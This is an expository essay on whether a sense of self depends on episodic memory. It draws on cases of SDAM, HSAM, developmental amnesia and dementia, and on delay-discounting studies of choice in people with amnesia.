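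If people with SDAM were found to rate themselves accurately, the same doubt would apply to them. A correct answer to "Are you patient?" might come from a settled belief or from a moment's imagination, and only the belief counts as part of a self-concept in this debate. SDAM may well leave that kind of imagination intact, even though AA, BB and CC had trouble imagining future events, because Juskenaite and colleagues mean something less than a detailed scene with a time and place.

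### People who never had normal episodic memory

Developmental amnesia, which results from early brain damage, is the closest comparison to SDAM. People with it have profoundly impaired episodic memory all their lives but learn facts relatively well. Any self-knowledge they have as adults can't come from memories formed before an injury, though W.J.'s or D.B.'s might have.

Picard and colleagues (2013) tested the self-concept of two people with developmental amnesia. According to Halilova's summary in *Temporal Self-Appraisal in Developmental Amnesia* (2019), both had developed a coherent, many-sided picture of themselves that was generally no different from other people's, although slightly more positive.

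Halilova studied H.C., a 30-year-old woman who was born prematurely and probably had trouble breathing soon after birth. Her hippocampus is about 30 percent smaller than normal on each side. She finished high school, spent two years in college and has held several jobs. To find out whether H.C. had views about how she had changed, Halilova asked her to rate her personality as it was then, as it had been five years earlier and as she expected it to be five years later. Most people say they have changed more in the past few years than they will in the next few, a pattern psychologists call the end of history illusion.

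H.C. also reported more change in her past than she expected in her future. Across five broad traits, she reported a total change of 17 points over the past five years and expected a change of 4 over the next five. The averages for 24 other people were 13.5 and 9.5. When H.C. took the test again online six months later, her totals were 14 and 4, while a new group of 100 people averaged 9.4 and 7.6. She did not differ significantly from either group. She also rated her social skills higher as an adult than in her school years. In the first test, the improvement she reported since high school was significantly larger than the other participants', but the difference was no longer reliable when Halilova compared her with 36 people who had similarly high self-esteem.

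H.C. therefore has a settled opinion of what she used to be like, and it hardly changes from one test to the next. The study can't establish whether that opinion is right, because nobody who knew her was asked to rate her too. She could have produced the same pattern by relying on the common belief that people mature with age. Her self-concept may also lack detail. When asked on another occasion to describe herself in a paragraph, she used general words such as "friendly" and "loyal" and said nothing about the circumstances of her life. Halilova mentions this as unpublished and preliminary, but a rating scale would have missed it, because H.C. only has to choose a number for each word she is given.

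These findings make it likely that someone with SDAM can form a self-concept without reliving events. McKinnon has no known injury and had no difficulty with the ordinary demands of a job, so she has had at least as good a chance as H.C. to learn about herself. A defender of the episodic necessity claim could still reply that H.C.'s episodic memory is severely impaired but not absent, and the same objection applies to McKinnon.

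### The facts behind "I am"

A person may know that she is generous without being able to say why she thinks so. Grilli and Verfaellie (2015), in *Supporting the self-concept with memory*, examined what people use to support such beliefs about themselves. They compared eight people with amnesia from medial temporal lobe damage with 12 people without amnesia. Everyone completed eight sentences beginning "I am" and ranked them. For each of their top four, participants explained in their own words why it was true, and the researchers then asked them for six specific events that illustrated it.

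When they could explain their self-descriptions freely, people with amnesia and people with ordinary memory both relied mostly on personal facts. Someone who wrote "I am a father" might say that he has two sons and coaches their football team, without describing any match. When the researchers asked for single events, the people with ordinary memory could produce them, and the people with amnesia mostly could not. So even people who can relive their past do not seem to do so much when they justify what they say about themselves.

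The amnesic participants also gave fewer personal facts than the others, and the shortage was greater for traits than for roles. They were also less likely to put a trait among their top four statements. Traits may be harder for them because a role comes with facts, such as children's names or a job title, while "I am generous" needs examples, which tend to come from events. Grilli and Verfaellie argue in *Personal semantic memory*, a review of research on amnesia, that many facts about one's life are close to experience and that people need the medial temporal lobe to retrieve them, though less than they need it for events. Patients with damage there have trouble retrieving a fact such as "my first child was born during a blizzard" but not one such as "I have four siblings".

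People with SDAM may not have this shortage of facts. DR, the Italian woman with the condition, gave far more factual details about her life than the women she was compared with, and her medial temporal lobes are not known to be damaged. She might have no trouble explaining why she considers herself generous. But people with SDAM forgot much of a hospital tour within a week, and if they lose the small facts of ordinary days that fast, they too could have plenty of facts to support their roles but few to support their traits. Repeating this experiment with people who have SDAM would be a fairly inexpensive way to settle the question.

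One case suggests that a person can become less sure of his own traits when he loses his past. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, tested S.G., who lost memories of his earlier life after his brain was short of oxygen. He and others decided whether words described themselves or another person, and later tried to recognise the words. Healthy people, and two patients whose brain damage had spared their old memories, were better at recognising words they had judged in relation to themselves. S.G. was not, and he was less certain than they were of his own traits. K.C. had also lost his past but still rated himself consistently. The two men had different injuries and did different tasks, so it is hard to say which of them is the exception. S.G. also lost his memories suddenly, and being unable to remember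 a life that everyone around him remembers gave him a reason to doubt himself that people with SDAM have never had.

### Memories that feel like someone else's

After a car hit him, R.B. could accurately remember scenes from his life, but the memories did not feel like his own. Klein and Nichols (2012) take this to mean that the ordinary sense of being the person in a memory has two sources, one that supplies the scene and another that adds the feeling that it is one's own. On their account, R.B. had lost only the second.

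*The experience of ownership in memory* (2019), a philosopher's summary of a chapter on this feeling, calls R.B. the one relatively clear example of the disorder. The evidence is mainly what he said in interviews, and one critic has argued that Klein and Nichols's account of his experience is implausible. It is also disputed whether a memory has to feel like one's own to count as a memory. If it does, R.B. had only something resembling one. Philosophers have drawn conclusions about personal identity from his case, but its lesson for psychology is more modest. A person may describe an event correctly and in detail without feeling any tie to whoever lived through it, so the number of details someone recalls can't be used to measure self-continuity.

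McKinnon's reaction to her wedding album sounds similar, since she knows she is the bride but feels that she is watching a stranger's wedding. However, she is reacting to photographs and has no remembered scene of her own, whereas R.B. remembered scenes that did not feel like his. R.B. also knew from experience how it felt for a memory to be his and could notice when that feeling had gone, while McKinnon has to guess what the feeling is like.

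Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, separates the feeling of being the same person from any evidence a person could give for it. People cite their traits, body or memories as evidence, but all of these change. He thinks the feeling comes from being the one who is having the experience, which seems the same at every age, and does not depend on reasons. This would fit McKinnon's remark that when she isn't looking at old pictures, she feels she has always been the 60-year-old she is now. It would also explain how H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, could remain sure of his identity for decades. He even worried that he might have done something wrong and forgotten it, which suggests that he thought of himself as having a past.

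Klein's view has more difficulty explaining C.W., another man with dense amnesia, who constantly says that he is conscious for the first time. If the feeling of sameness didn't depend on memory at all, C.W. should have it too. But C.W. forgets what happened moments ago, whereas people with SDAM remembered the hospital tour as well as other people did for at least 12 hours. His case is therefore no reason to expect people with SDAM to feel newly awake each morning, and none of them has reported feeling that way.

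### Being the same person and telling the story

Davis (2023), in *Do episodic & semantic autobiographical memory contribute to self-continuity?*, compared three amnesic men in New Zealand, aged 54, 58 and 68, with 19 healthy men. The amnesic men had lost varying amounts of episodic memory but kept most of their knowledge of facts. All 22 men told their life stories and answered questions about whether and why they were still the same person. The amnesic men did not differ significantly from the healthy men in how well they connected events with their own characters or in their sense of having remained the same person. In a computer analysis of their wording, two of the three spent less of the story setting the scene, and one of those two also had less plot.

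With 19 people to compare against, the usual test for a single patient detects only scores more than about two standard deviations from the average, so it would miss a moderate weakness in any of the three cases. Other work at the University of Auckland, on three people with sudden amnesia, was less reassuring. All three described their present traits accurately and saw themselves as the same people over time. But the two with the most severe memory loss had a weaker self-concept and felt less connected to their past, and all three told somewhat less continuous stories.

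In the largest of these studies, *The Persistence of the Self over Time in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Tippett, Prebble and Addis (2018) interviewed 15 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, 15 with milder memory problems that often precede it, and 25 healthy older people. Participants said whether they were the same person as in their early twenties and explained how that could be true despite everything that had changed. One person in each patient group was too tired to finish that interview. Coders who did not know which group each person was in graded the explanations on five levels, from naming an unchanged habit to weighing several theories.

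| | Healthy | Milder memory problems | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they were the same person | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Gave the simplest kind of explanation | 16% | 14% | 50% |
| Gave one of the two most developed kinds | About 70% | About 70% | About 30% |

In another session, participants talked for up to ten minutes about each of four periods of their lives. The stories of people with Alzheimer's disease were harder to follow in time, had weaker themes and explained less about how one event had led to another. People with milder problems kept events in order and their themes coherent, but explained causes less well. A person can therefore still believe they are the same person even when their life story has become less coherent.

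Within the Alzheimer's group, people who told stories with clearer causes were less likely to say they were the same person, with a correlation of −0.84. A man who can explain how his divorce changed him has a reason to answer no. Tippett and colleagues suspect that some participants who doubted their sameness were thinking harder about the question and had not lost any sense of continuity. More than half of the healthy group did not give a plain yes either. They probably meant that their characters had changed, and are unlikely to have believed that somebody else had lived their youth. A yes-or-no question about being the same person therefore mixes up self-concept with self-continuity, and would do so for people with SDAM too.

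Other research on dementia finds that a sense of continuity is common but not universal. *The Seven Selves of Dementia* cites a study in which 79 percent of people with dementia had one, and those without it were in poorer psychological health. *Autobiographical memory in Alzheimer's disease*, a review, reports that patients consider their most important memories just as central to who they are as healthy people do. But in a 2004 study, Addis and Tippett found that 20 people with Alzheimer's disease had a weaker, vaguer and more negative sense of identity than people without it. The disease impairs knowledge of facts and general thinking along with episodic memory, so a weak life story in these patients is little reason to expect one in people with SDAM. The group with milder problems is a better guide, but even they may have put so much effort into getting dates and events right that they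 had little left for explaining them.

People can also earn credit in a life-story interview for things they do not personally remember. Most people in a given culture know which events belong in a biography, such as starting school, getting a job, marrying and having children. People with Alzheimer's disease mentioned about as many of these as healthy people did. McKinnon has memorised the funny stories about her wedding from the album, and she could probably tell her life in good order, with causes and themes, from what she has read and heard. A coder would rightly give her full marks for coherence, because a story built from facts can be coherent. But she feels as if much of it happened to someone else, and an interviewer would have to ask about that separately because it would not show in the transcript.

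## Choosing and planning at the two extremes

A life story includes a future as well as a past, and many psychologists think people use their memories to prepare for it. On this view, people imagine future events by combining pieces of remembered events in new ways. Episodic future thinking is psychologists' term for imagining a particular event in one's own future in detail. Someone tempted to pay a fee to withdraw her retirement savings early might picture herself at 75, unable to afford the train to see her grandchildren, and leave the money where it is.

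Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, attribute a strong version of this idea to Pascal Boyer, who proposed in 2008 that imagining the future curbs short-sighted behaviour. If Boyer is right, people with HSAM might be unusually patient, because they have more events to draw on, and people with SDAM might be unusually short-sighted. But the effect could be the opposite. Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, mentions a rival proposal that imagining a future reward makes people think about the unpleasant wait for it, and so makes them more inclined to take what they can have now.

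### Putting a number on patience

Psychologists usually test these ideas with money. Most people value $100 less if they have to wait for it, and the longer the wait, the less they value it. This is delay discounting, and a common formula for it is

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of money, D is the delay, V is what the delayed money is worth to the person now, and k is the person's discount rate. The higher k is, the faster the value falls. The table shows what $100 is worth to two people, with D measured in days.

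| Delay | Person with k = 0.01 | Person with k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| 30 days | $77 | $40 |
| One year | $22 | $5 |

If someone offers them a choice between $60 now and $100 in 30 days, the first person will wait and the second will take the $60. Under the formula, a reward loses half its value after 1/k days, which is 100 days for the first person and 20 for the second.

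To estimate a person's k, researchers offer a series of choices like this one and adjust the smaller amount until the person has no preference. They repeat this with other delays. Someone with a high k isn't necessarily making a mistake, since a person who can't pay this week's rent has a good reason to take the $60. But steep discounting tends to go with smoking, gambling and heavy credit card borrowing, according to *Links between autobiographical memory richness and temporal discounting in older adults*.

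### HSAM and the future

The 2024 review of HSAM research by Talbot and colleagues covers several studies of how people with HSAM imagine the future and solve problems, but it reports no measurements of delay discounting, so it is unknown whether they are more patient than others.

The most direct evidence comes from RS, a woman with HSAM. Gibson and colleagues gave her single words and asked her to imagine events in her own future that the words brought to mind. She described these events in more detail than the comparison group did. But she did no better than the group at constructing scenes unrelated to her life, such as ones from Cinderella, and she repeated herself more. Her advantage in imagining events therefore seems limited to her own life, as is the memory advantage of people with HSAM.

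This gives some support to the idea that people build imagined futures out of remembered events. However, RS has been diagnosed with autism, obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and an anxious person may describe a future event in detail because she has worried about it many times. A detailed forecast also helps with a decision only if it is roughly right, and Gibson and colleagues did not test whether the events RS imagined later happened.

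Other researchers asked 33 people with HSAM to predict how emotional they would feel about an approaching election. People often choose between options by considering how each would make them feel, so anyone who could predict this unusually well would have an advantage in planning. The people with HSAM predicted their feelings no better than the comparison group, and they recalled them no better three weeks or six months after the election.

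The two papers reporting these results received the lowest quality ratings of the twenty in the review, and a national election may be a poor test of how well someone can predict their feelings about a new job or a divorce. Still, the results count against the assumption that people who remember more of their past are better at predicting how they will feel. The memories may not help if people don't consult them when predicting, or if they are mostly about what happened rather than how it felt.

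People with HSAM do not appear to be more inventive either. In one study, 14 of them did not differ reliably from others on tests of creative thinking, although they might be expected to have more ideas if people make new ideas by recombining memories. In another study, people with HSAM had less tolerance for ambiguity. This could affect how they choose between a reward today and one a year away, which is usually less certain. They might prefer the immediate reward, or they might plan more carefully to reduce the uncertainty. Nobody has tested either possibility.

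Jill Price did poorly on a card-sorting test in which people must notice that a rule has changed and switch to a new one. Other people with HSAM have performed normally on related tests, so her difficulty is probably not part of the condition. K.C., who lost all his episodic memory in a motorcycle accident, completed all six stages of a version of the card-sorting test. His result suggests that a person can adjust to a new rule without being able to recall any event from their life.

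Experiments with ordinary participants also give little reason to expect HSAM to make people patient. In *A fragile effect* (2024), Duff, Olsen and colleagues asked people to write about and recall events from their past before choosing between immediate and delayed rewards. In the first experiment, this made them more patient by one measure of discounting but not by another. In the third, recalling past events did not make people more patient than any of three comparison tasks did. *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* likewise describes recalling past events as a less reliable way to reduce discounting than imagining future ones. If the memories of a person with HSAM affect her patience at all, they probably do so when she uses them to think about the future.

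### SDAM and the future

No published study appears to have measured delay discounting, planning or any other kind of decision-making in people with SDAM. The closest evidence is that the first three people identified with the condition had trouble imagining future events, which makes people with SDAM a good group in which to test Boyer's idea.

Susie McKinnon's steady job and her cruises are only weak evidence that she isn't reckless, because her husband may have booked the cruises and many people with steady jobs are bad at saving. A delay discounting test takes less than an hour and needs only a computer, so it would be easy to add to the next study of SDAM. For now, the best evidence on choosing without episodic memory again comes from people with amnesia.

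### Choosing about money in amnesia

Kwan asked K.C. and five other people with amnesia to imagine future events in response to single words. K.C. gave fewer details than 99 percent of people would be expected to. Two others were clearly impaired, two were borderline, and one, L.D., was in the low average range.

The six then chose between an immediate sum and either $100 or $2,000 after a delay of a week to ten years, all in imaginary money. They all discounted delayed rewards at a rate that was normal compared with 20 healthy people. K.C.'s patience was at about the 50th percentile for the smaller reward and the 63rd for the larger one. In a second task, the participants chose between a certain sum and a chance of winning more, and all six had a normal attitude to risk too.

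Kwan asked the amnesic participants afterwards how they had decided. D.A. had estimated inflation and interest rates. K.C. and three others said they had followed a gut feeling, and K.C. supposed he would put the money in the bank. None of them reported picturing how they would spend the money unless Kwan asked. She did not interview the healthy participants in the same way, and they may not have pictured anything either. If healthy people also answer such questions from a gut feeling or a rule about interest, the task does not show how imagining the future affects a decision.

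S.G., who lost the memories of his earlier life after a cardiac arrest, shows the same pattern. He could not imagine events in his own future, although he could imagine fictitious events that did not involve him and were not set at a particular time. *Episodic future thinking and future-based decision-making in a case of retrograde amnesia* (2018) reports that he had normal attitudes to the future and discounted future rewards at a normal rate. Unlike K.C., he could still form new memories fairly well, which makes him more like a person with SDAM. But he had lost memories he once had, and his habits of saving and spending may date from before the loss.

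The task can detect poor judgement. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation* compared 41 healthy people with 12 people who had damage to an area low in the front of the brain, and the patients discounted future rewards more steeply. This makes it less likely that K.C. and S.G. scored normally despite a serious problem, though the task could easily miss a slight one in a single person.

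People with amnesia, like most people, discount losses less than gains, perhaps because they dread an outstanding bill and would rather pay it now. Some psychologists thought that this required imagining the wait. In *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024) gave six people with amnesia and 14 healthy people choices about gaining or losing $100. The difference in discounting between losses and gains was about as large in both groups. They suggest that people can take dread into account by knowing that they hate owing money, without imagining a particular anxious week.

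Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the switch looks inconsistent. One explanation is that people imagine how much they would regret turning down a certain prize and getting nothing. But Craver, Cova and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in K.C., who could not imagine any future experience of his own (*An Allais paradox without mental time travel*).

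*Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* reports that Alzheimer's disease disrupts mental processes that people need both for valuing delayed rewards and for imagining future events. This gives some support to the claim that a person has to imagine future events to value a future reward. But dementia can also damage the parts of the brain that weigh up rewards, and it affects general reasoning. People with amnesia from more limited damage are a better test of what memory contributes, and they generally choose normally. The results therefore count strongly against the claim, though imagining an event might still help.

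### The dispute over cues

Healthy people become more willing to wait for a reward if they first imagine an event that will take place when it arrives. In 2015, two teams reported conflicting results on whether this also works for people with amnesia.

In Boston, Palombo and colleagues asked participants to imagine spending the reward in a particular way, such as $54 at a bar in a month's time. The healthy participants became more patient, but the amnesic ones did not. In Toronto, Kwan, Craver and colleagues asked the six people described above to imagine events from their own plans, such as a granddaughter's birthday party. *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice* concluded that people with amnesia could still become more patient in response to such cues.

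The two groups of patients were similar in age, test scores and brain damage, so an overall difference between them is not an obvious explanation. But people within the Toronto group varied widely. In the table below, a low percentile in the third column means the person imagined future events in little detail, and a low percentile in the last column means the cues did little to increase the person's patience.

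| Person | Cause of amnesia | Detail of imagined events | Effect of the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | Motorcycle accident | Below 1st percentile | 5th |
| D.G. | Cardiac arrest | Below 1st | 73rd to 75th |
| S.N. | Stroke | 2nd | 27th to 30th |
| D.A. | Brain infection | 4th to 5th | 18th |
| B.L. | Electrocution and cardiac arrest | 7th to 8th | 88th to 90th |
| L.D. | Surgery for epilepsy | 18th to 19th | 30th to 32nd |

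These percentiles make the cues look more effective than they were. They compare each person with healthy people, some of whom became less patient after the cues, so a person could fall within the normal range without becoming more patient. Kwan writes in her thesis that only a few of the six showed the effect, most notably D.G. and B.L. The teams' results therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest, since one team found no effect in its patients and the other found a clear effect in perhaps two of six.

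The type of injury may explain some of the variation. K.C. and D.A., who responded least, had the most widespread damage to the memory areas on both sides of the brain. D.G. and B.L. had both suffered a loss of oxygen, which can cause more limited damage. A scan showed that B.L.'s damage was mostly confined to one part of the hippocampus, but D.G. could not be scanned because of an implanted defibrillator. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, especially as healthy people also vary widely in how they respond to cues.

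The difference in cues probably matters too. A man with amnesia may know that his granddaughter has a birthday next month and that he wants to buy her a present. Those facts could make him value money next month even if he can't picture the party. He would have no comparable facts to help him with an invented evening at a bar. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* found that older adults' memory for facts about their own lives was related to how they discounted, which supports this explanation.

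The personal cues could also have worked by helping the patients imagine events. About a year after the first imagination test, Kwan asked five of the six to imagine events again, this time using their own plans as prompts. Three, including B.L., gave more detail than they had in response to single words, so B.L.'s greater patience might have come from better imagining. D.G.'s descriptions of future events did not become more detailed and were still poorer than those of 99 percent of people. He is the best evidence that a cue can make someone more patient without their imagining a detailed scene, but he is only one person, and the test he took gives variable results.

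The Boston team had participants describe what they imagined. The patients described particular events, but in very little detail. Among the healthy participants, those who gave more sensory detail became more willing to wait. Kwan and colleagues did not ask for descriptions during the choice task, so nobody knows whether their participants were imagining scenes or just thinking about facts.

In another study in 2016, Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie tested factual thinking about the future. They asked people to name things they could buy with the later reward, which doesn't require imagining an event. This made healthy people more patient but at first made people with amnesia less patient, possibly because they lost track of when the purchases would happen. When the researchers displayed the items next to the choice, both groups became more patient. Factual thinking can therefore make people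 more patient if something keeps the facts linked to the later option. In the Toronto study, the name of the planned event also stayed on the screen while participants chose.

Amnesia can also limit factual thinking about the future. Race, Keane and Verfaellie (2012), in *Losing Sight of the Future*, found that people with amnesia were impaired at imagining the future of public issues unrelated to their own lives. They may need a prompt or a written reminder to use facts that others would recall unaided. People with SDAM are less likely to need that help, because they learn facts well and have no known damage to the brain areas damaged in amnesia.

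Vivid scenes may not be what makes healthy people patient either. Kinley (2024) argues that they may not become more patient by simulating the experience of the reward, though that seems the obvious explanation. *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* reports that imagining events other than the present one can also reduce discounting, so part of the benefit may come from taking one's mind off what is available now. The people with damage low in the front of the brain also became more patient after cues, though they were poor at imagining future events.

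The two 2015 studies differ in both their cues and their patients, so neither can separate the two explanations. A study that could would need to give the same people with amnesia both kinds of cue and have them describe what comes to mind. For now, the difference in cues seems the better explanation for the disagreement between the teams, and differences in brain damage may explain why people in the Toronto group responded so differently from one another.

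### Learning from what happens

In the standard money tasks, participants do not have to wait out the delays they choose. A participant who says she would rather have $100 in a year goes straight to the next question. She can answer from what she already knows about money and about herself.

In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) let seven people with amnesia and 16 healthy people either look immediately at a photograph partly covered by black lines or wait up to 25 seconds to see it uncovered. The healthy participants became less willing to wait as the delay grew. The people with amnesia responded less to the delay and often kept choosing to wait, but they chose normally between imaginary sums of money.

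People trapped in the present would be expected to do the opposite. Waiting isn't clearly bad judgement either. It gave a better picture and had little downside, because the researchers added pauses so that people who always took the covered photograph finished no sooner. The result does suggest that people with amnesia make less use of how the last few waits felt. People with SDAM might do better at this, because they remembered a hospital tour as well as anyone else for at least 12 hours.

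K.C. had a similar difficulty with a card game. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from several decks, some of which pay large prizes but lose money overall, while others pay smaller prizes but make money overall. Healthy players gradually learn to prefer the better decks. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues (2016), in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour in a person*, found that K.C. never learned this preference and slightly favoured short-term gains. They then gave him the Toronto Gambling Task, which measures impulsiveness and risk-taking separately and does not depend on remembering earlier turns. On this task, he was neither impulsive nor drawn to risk.

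K.C. probably did badly on the first game because he could not learn which decks lost money, not because he didn't care about later losses. Other people with damage to the hippocampus have also failed to learn the better decks, even when they could draw cards without a pause, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*. As a group, they showed no preference for any deck, whereas people with damage to the front of the brain tended to choose the large, risky prizes.

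Even the card game differs from learning from a particular mistake, because it repeats the same choice many times. Suppose a woman lends her brother-in-law $500, he never pays it back, and two years later he asks for another loan. In her place, K.C. would have had no memory of the first loan. A woman with SDAM could refuse if she had learned as a fact that he doesn't repay his debts. She would be worse off if she had thought nothing of it at the time and needed the details later, because people with SDAM seem to lose such details quickly. A woman with HSAM could probably name the day of the week she lent the money, but it is unknown whether she would be any better at refusing.

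### Promises and relationships

The discounting formula predicts that people will break some of their resolutions. Imagine a person with a k of 0.05 choosing between $60 in 365 days and $100 in 395 days. Today, the $60 is worth about $3.12 to her and the $100 about $4.82, so she resolves to wait for the $100. A year later, the $60 is available immediately, while the $100 is still 30 days away and worth only $40 to her, so the formula predicts that she will take the $60.

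To keep her promise, she needs something that k does not measure, such as loyalty to the person she promised or a feeling that her earlier decision still binds her. Someone who can't relive making a promise may still know that she made it and care about keeping her word. But McKinnon feels as though her wedding photographs show a stranger's wedding, and a vow may feel less binding to someone with no sense of having been there when she made it, though McKinnon's long marriage suggests that it doesn't have to. None of the money studies tested this, because no participant had to stick to an earlier choice.

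A person also has to remember a promise at the right moment, for example when she passes the shop where she said she would buy milk. In the 2024 review, Talbot and colleagues cite two single-case studies of people with HSAM who had ordinary scores on tests of remembering to do things, so this skill is apparently different from recalling the day one made a promise.

Decisions about relationships are even less like a choice between two sums of money. A woman deciding whether to leave her husband has to judge how he has treated her and how she would feel alone. If she forgets quarrels quickly, as McKinnon does, she may find it easier to stay in a good marriage but may also stay too long in a bad one. If she remembers every quarrel, she has more evidence but may give too much weight to something he said eleven years ago.

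Knowledge of one's own life can also go out of date. Cole, Morrison and Barak (2016), in *Amnesia and future thinking*, describe HCM, a man with amnesia who had few memories of his recent life. He imagined fewer future events than other people did, and those he imagined were out of date. Someone like him might answer every question about money sensibly and still plan a weekend with friends who have moved away. People with SDAM keep learning facts about their lives, so they should be less likely to make this mistake.

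## Whether the evidence shows that selfhood depends on remembering

K.C. lost all his episodic memory in a motorcycle accident but could still describe his own character and make sensible choices about money. Cases like his seem to refute the claim that no one can have or keep a self without episodic memory (the episodic necessity claim). The refutation takes several steps, some better supported than others.

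### The argument step by step

The case against the claim has four premises:

1. If a self requires episodic memory, then no one without episodic memory has a self.
2. Some people have no episodic memory.
3. At least one of these people has a self.
4. At least one person has a self and has never had episodic memory.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a person can have a self without episodic memory. Premise 4 adds that a person can also form a self without it. The argument is valid only if "self" means the same thing throughout. If premise 3 is about self-concept, for example, nothing follows about numerical identity.

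Premise 1 only spells out what "requires" means, but a defender can avoid it by making a weaker claim. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2018), in *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, write that impaired autobiographical memory typically weakens the sense of self. As dementia progresses, people understand less about their own profession, family role and personal attributes. K.C.'s case can't refute this weaker claim, because he may be an exception. But the weaker claim doesn't rule out a self without episodic memory.

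The best support for premise 2 comes from D.B., who after a cardiac arrest could not recall any personal experience. Klein (2012) reports in *The sense of diachronic personal identity* that he also forgot new events within minutes. No one with SDAM has produced such a clear result, and even Susie McKinnon's very low vividness ratings don't rule out a little reliving. The clearest cases of missing episodic memory are therefore adults who lost it, rather than people who may have lacked it all their lives.

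Premise 3 is true if "self" means self-concept. K.C. could describe the man he had become since his accident.

The same is true of the belief that one has gone on existing. Klein asked D.B. whether he felt he was the same person as before his heart attack. D.B. said "well not really", because of his "head issues", but added that he had of course lived a long life and hoped to keep at it. He seems to have meant that his abilities had changed but that he was still the man who had lived that life. His answer is weaker evidence of what he felt than of what he believed, since any elderly man can infer that he has lived a long time.

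Premise 4 has the least support, because McKinnon and the people with developmental amnesia may all have a little episodic memory, and nobody has measured McKinnon's self-concept.

### Craver's method

In *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012), the philosopher Carl Craver recommends testing such claims in rounds. In each round, one states a precise version of the claim, looks for a person who falsifies it, and revises the claim to account for that person. Defenders of the claim must therefore specify what episodic memory does for a self.

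K.C. could describe his own character accurately without recalling events. He grew up with a normal memory, so this alone doesn't show that people can learn about their character without episodic memory. But his personality changed after the accident, and he learned about the change. It is less certain whether anyone can form a self-concept in the first place without episodic memory. McKinnon and the people with developmental amnesia are evidence that it is possible, but none of them is a clear-cut case.

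The defender could also claim that self-continuity depends on remembering, because no one can feel connected to the past without reliving some of it. This claim is harder to test. Tippett and colleagues, who studied life stories in Alzheimer's disease, distinguish "phenomenological continuity", which depends on reliving the past, from "semantic continuity", which rests on knowledge such as a life story and a personal chronology. *Concepts of self in dementia research* describes a similar distinction, in which "subjective" continuity includes the ability to relive the past. If feeling connected to the past simply means being able to relive it, the claim is true by definition and no evidence could count for or against it.

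To make the claim testable again, a defender would have to name something else that reliving provides, such as remorse or a feeling of still being bound by an old promise. Researchers could then look for people who have it but cannot relive their past.

Re-experiencing is also only one of the kinds of memory a self might depend on. The table summarizes the evidence for four of them. "Event information" means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with or without reliving it.

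| Does a self depend on... | Self-concept | Sense of self-continuity | Narrative identity | Numerical identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-experiencing | Refuted for keeping and updating one (K.C.); some evidence against for forming one | Refuted for the belief (D.B.); some support for the feeling (McKinnon's wedding photographs) | Some evidence against, from amnesia; untested in SDAM | No case can test this |
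| Event information | Refuted for keeping one (K.C., D.B.); untested for forming one | Refuted for the belief (D.B.); untested for the feeling | Supported, but people can learn the events from others | No case can test this |
| Personal facts | Accurate self-ratings survive the loss of many facts (D.B.); total loss untested | Supported as a help; untested as a necessity | Supported | No case can test this |
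| Trait knowledge | Part of a self-concept by definition | Untested, because Klein has found no one who lacks it | Untested | No case can test this |

Remembering facts about their own lives may help people explain their continuity more than it helps them believe in it. According to *The Seven Selves of Dementia*, the results of Tippett and colleagues suggest that people with better semantic continuity tend to give better explanations of how they have persisted, while people who are confident that they have persisted may give simpler and more general explanations.

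### Event information without reliving

Defenders of the episodic necessity claim can object that SDAM is a poor test of it. As the hospital tour suggested, people with SDAM may have memories of events, at least for a while, and lack only the experience of reliving them. If so, their selves may still depend on episodic memory. Brons's view that episodic memory consists of separate abilities makes this objection hard to dismiss.

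But many people believed the claim because they thought that reliving an event ties a person to the past, and accepting the objection means giving up that reason. Klein and colleagues gave this reason in 2004, but by 2012 Klein had concluded that episodic memory is clearly not necessary for a feeling of personal continuity. D.B. is also a counterexample to a version of the claim that replaces reliving with event information, because he could not describe any particular event in his past.

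### Albums and relatives

McKinnon knows about her wedding from an album and from her husband, Eric Green. These sources may do for her what episodic memory does for other people. Rau (2016), in *The Author, Not the Tale*, a philosophy thesis on memory and the self, calls such help "cognitive outsourcing" and finds it in both amnesia and dementia. The psychologist William Hirst, whose work Rau discusses, thought that the people around his amnesic patients partly made up for their loss by keeping memories for them.

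This help matters, but it consists of facts. If facts from an album can sustain a self, a self does not need episodic memory. Everyone relies on such facts for the start of their life. People know where they were born, for example, without remembering their birth.

McKinnon's life story doesn't have to depend on anyone's episodic memory, though a defender might point out that it often does, because Green relives the scenes he describes. A photograph, for example, can show what the bride wore even if everyone who was there has forgotten.

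McKinnon's reliance on records is also easy to exaggerate. Rau notes that McKinnon has no urge to document her life, and someone who needed constant reminders of who she was would presumably keep more records.

### Forming a self and keeping one

Episodic memory might be necessary for building a self in childhood but not for keeping one. This is the best reply for defenders of the view that selfhood depends on remembering, because K.C., D.B. and most other people with amnesia grew up with normal memory. Their cases therefore do not show whether a self can form without episodic memory.

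SDAM and developmental amnesia count against the claim that selfhood depends on remembering, but a defender could reply that self-concept forms from event memories that are later forgotten. For example, a girl with SDAM who is scolded for interrupting her teacher could remember it until bedtime, conclude that she interrupts too much, and keep that conclusion after she has forgotten the scene. The results of the hospital tour are compatible with this, although they came from adults and nobody has tested a child with SDAM.

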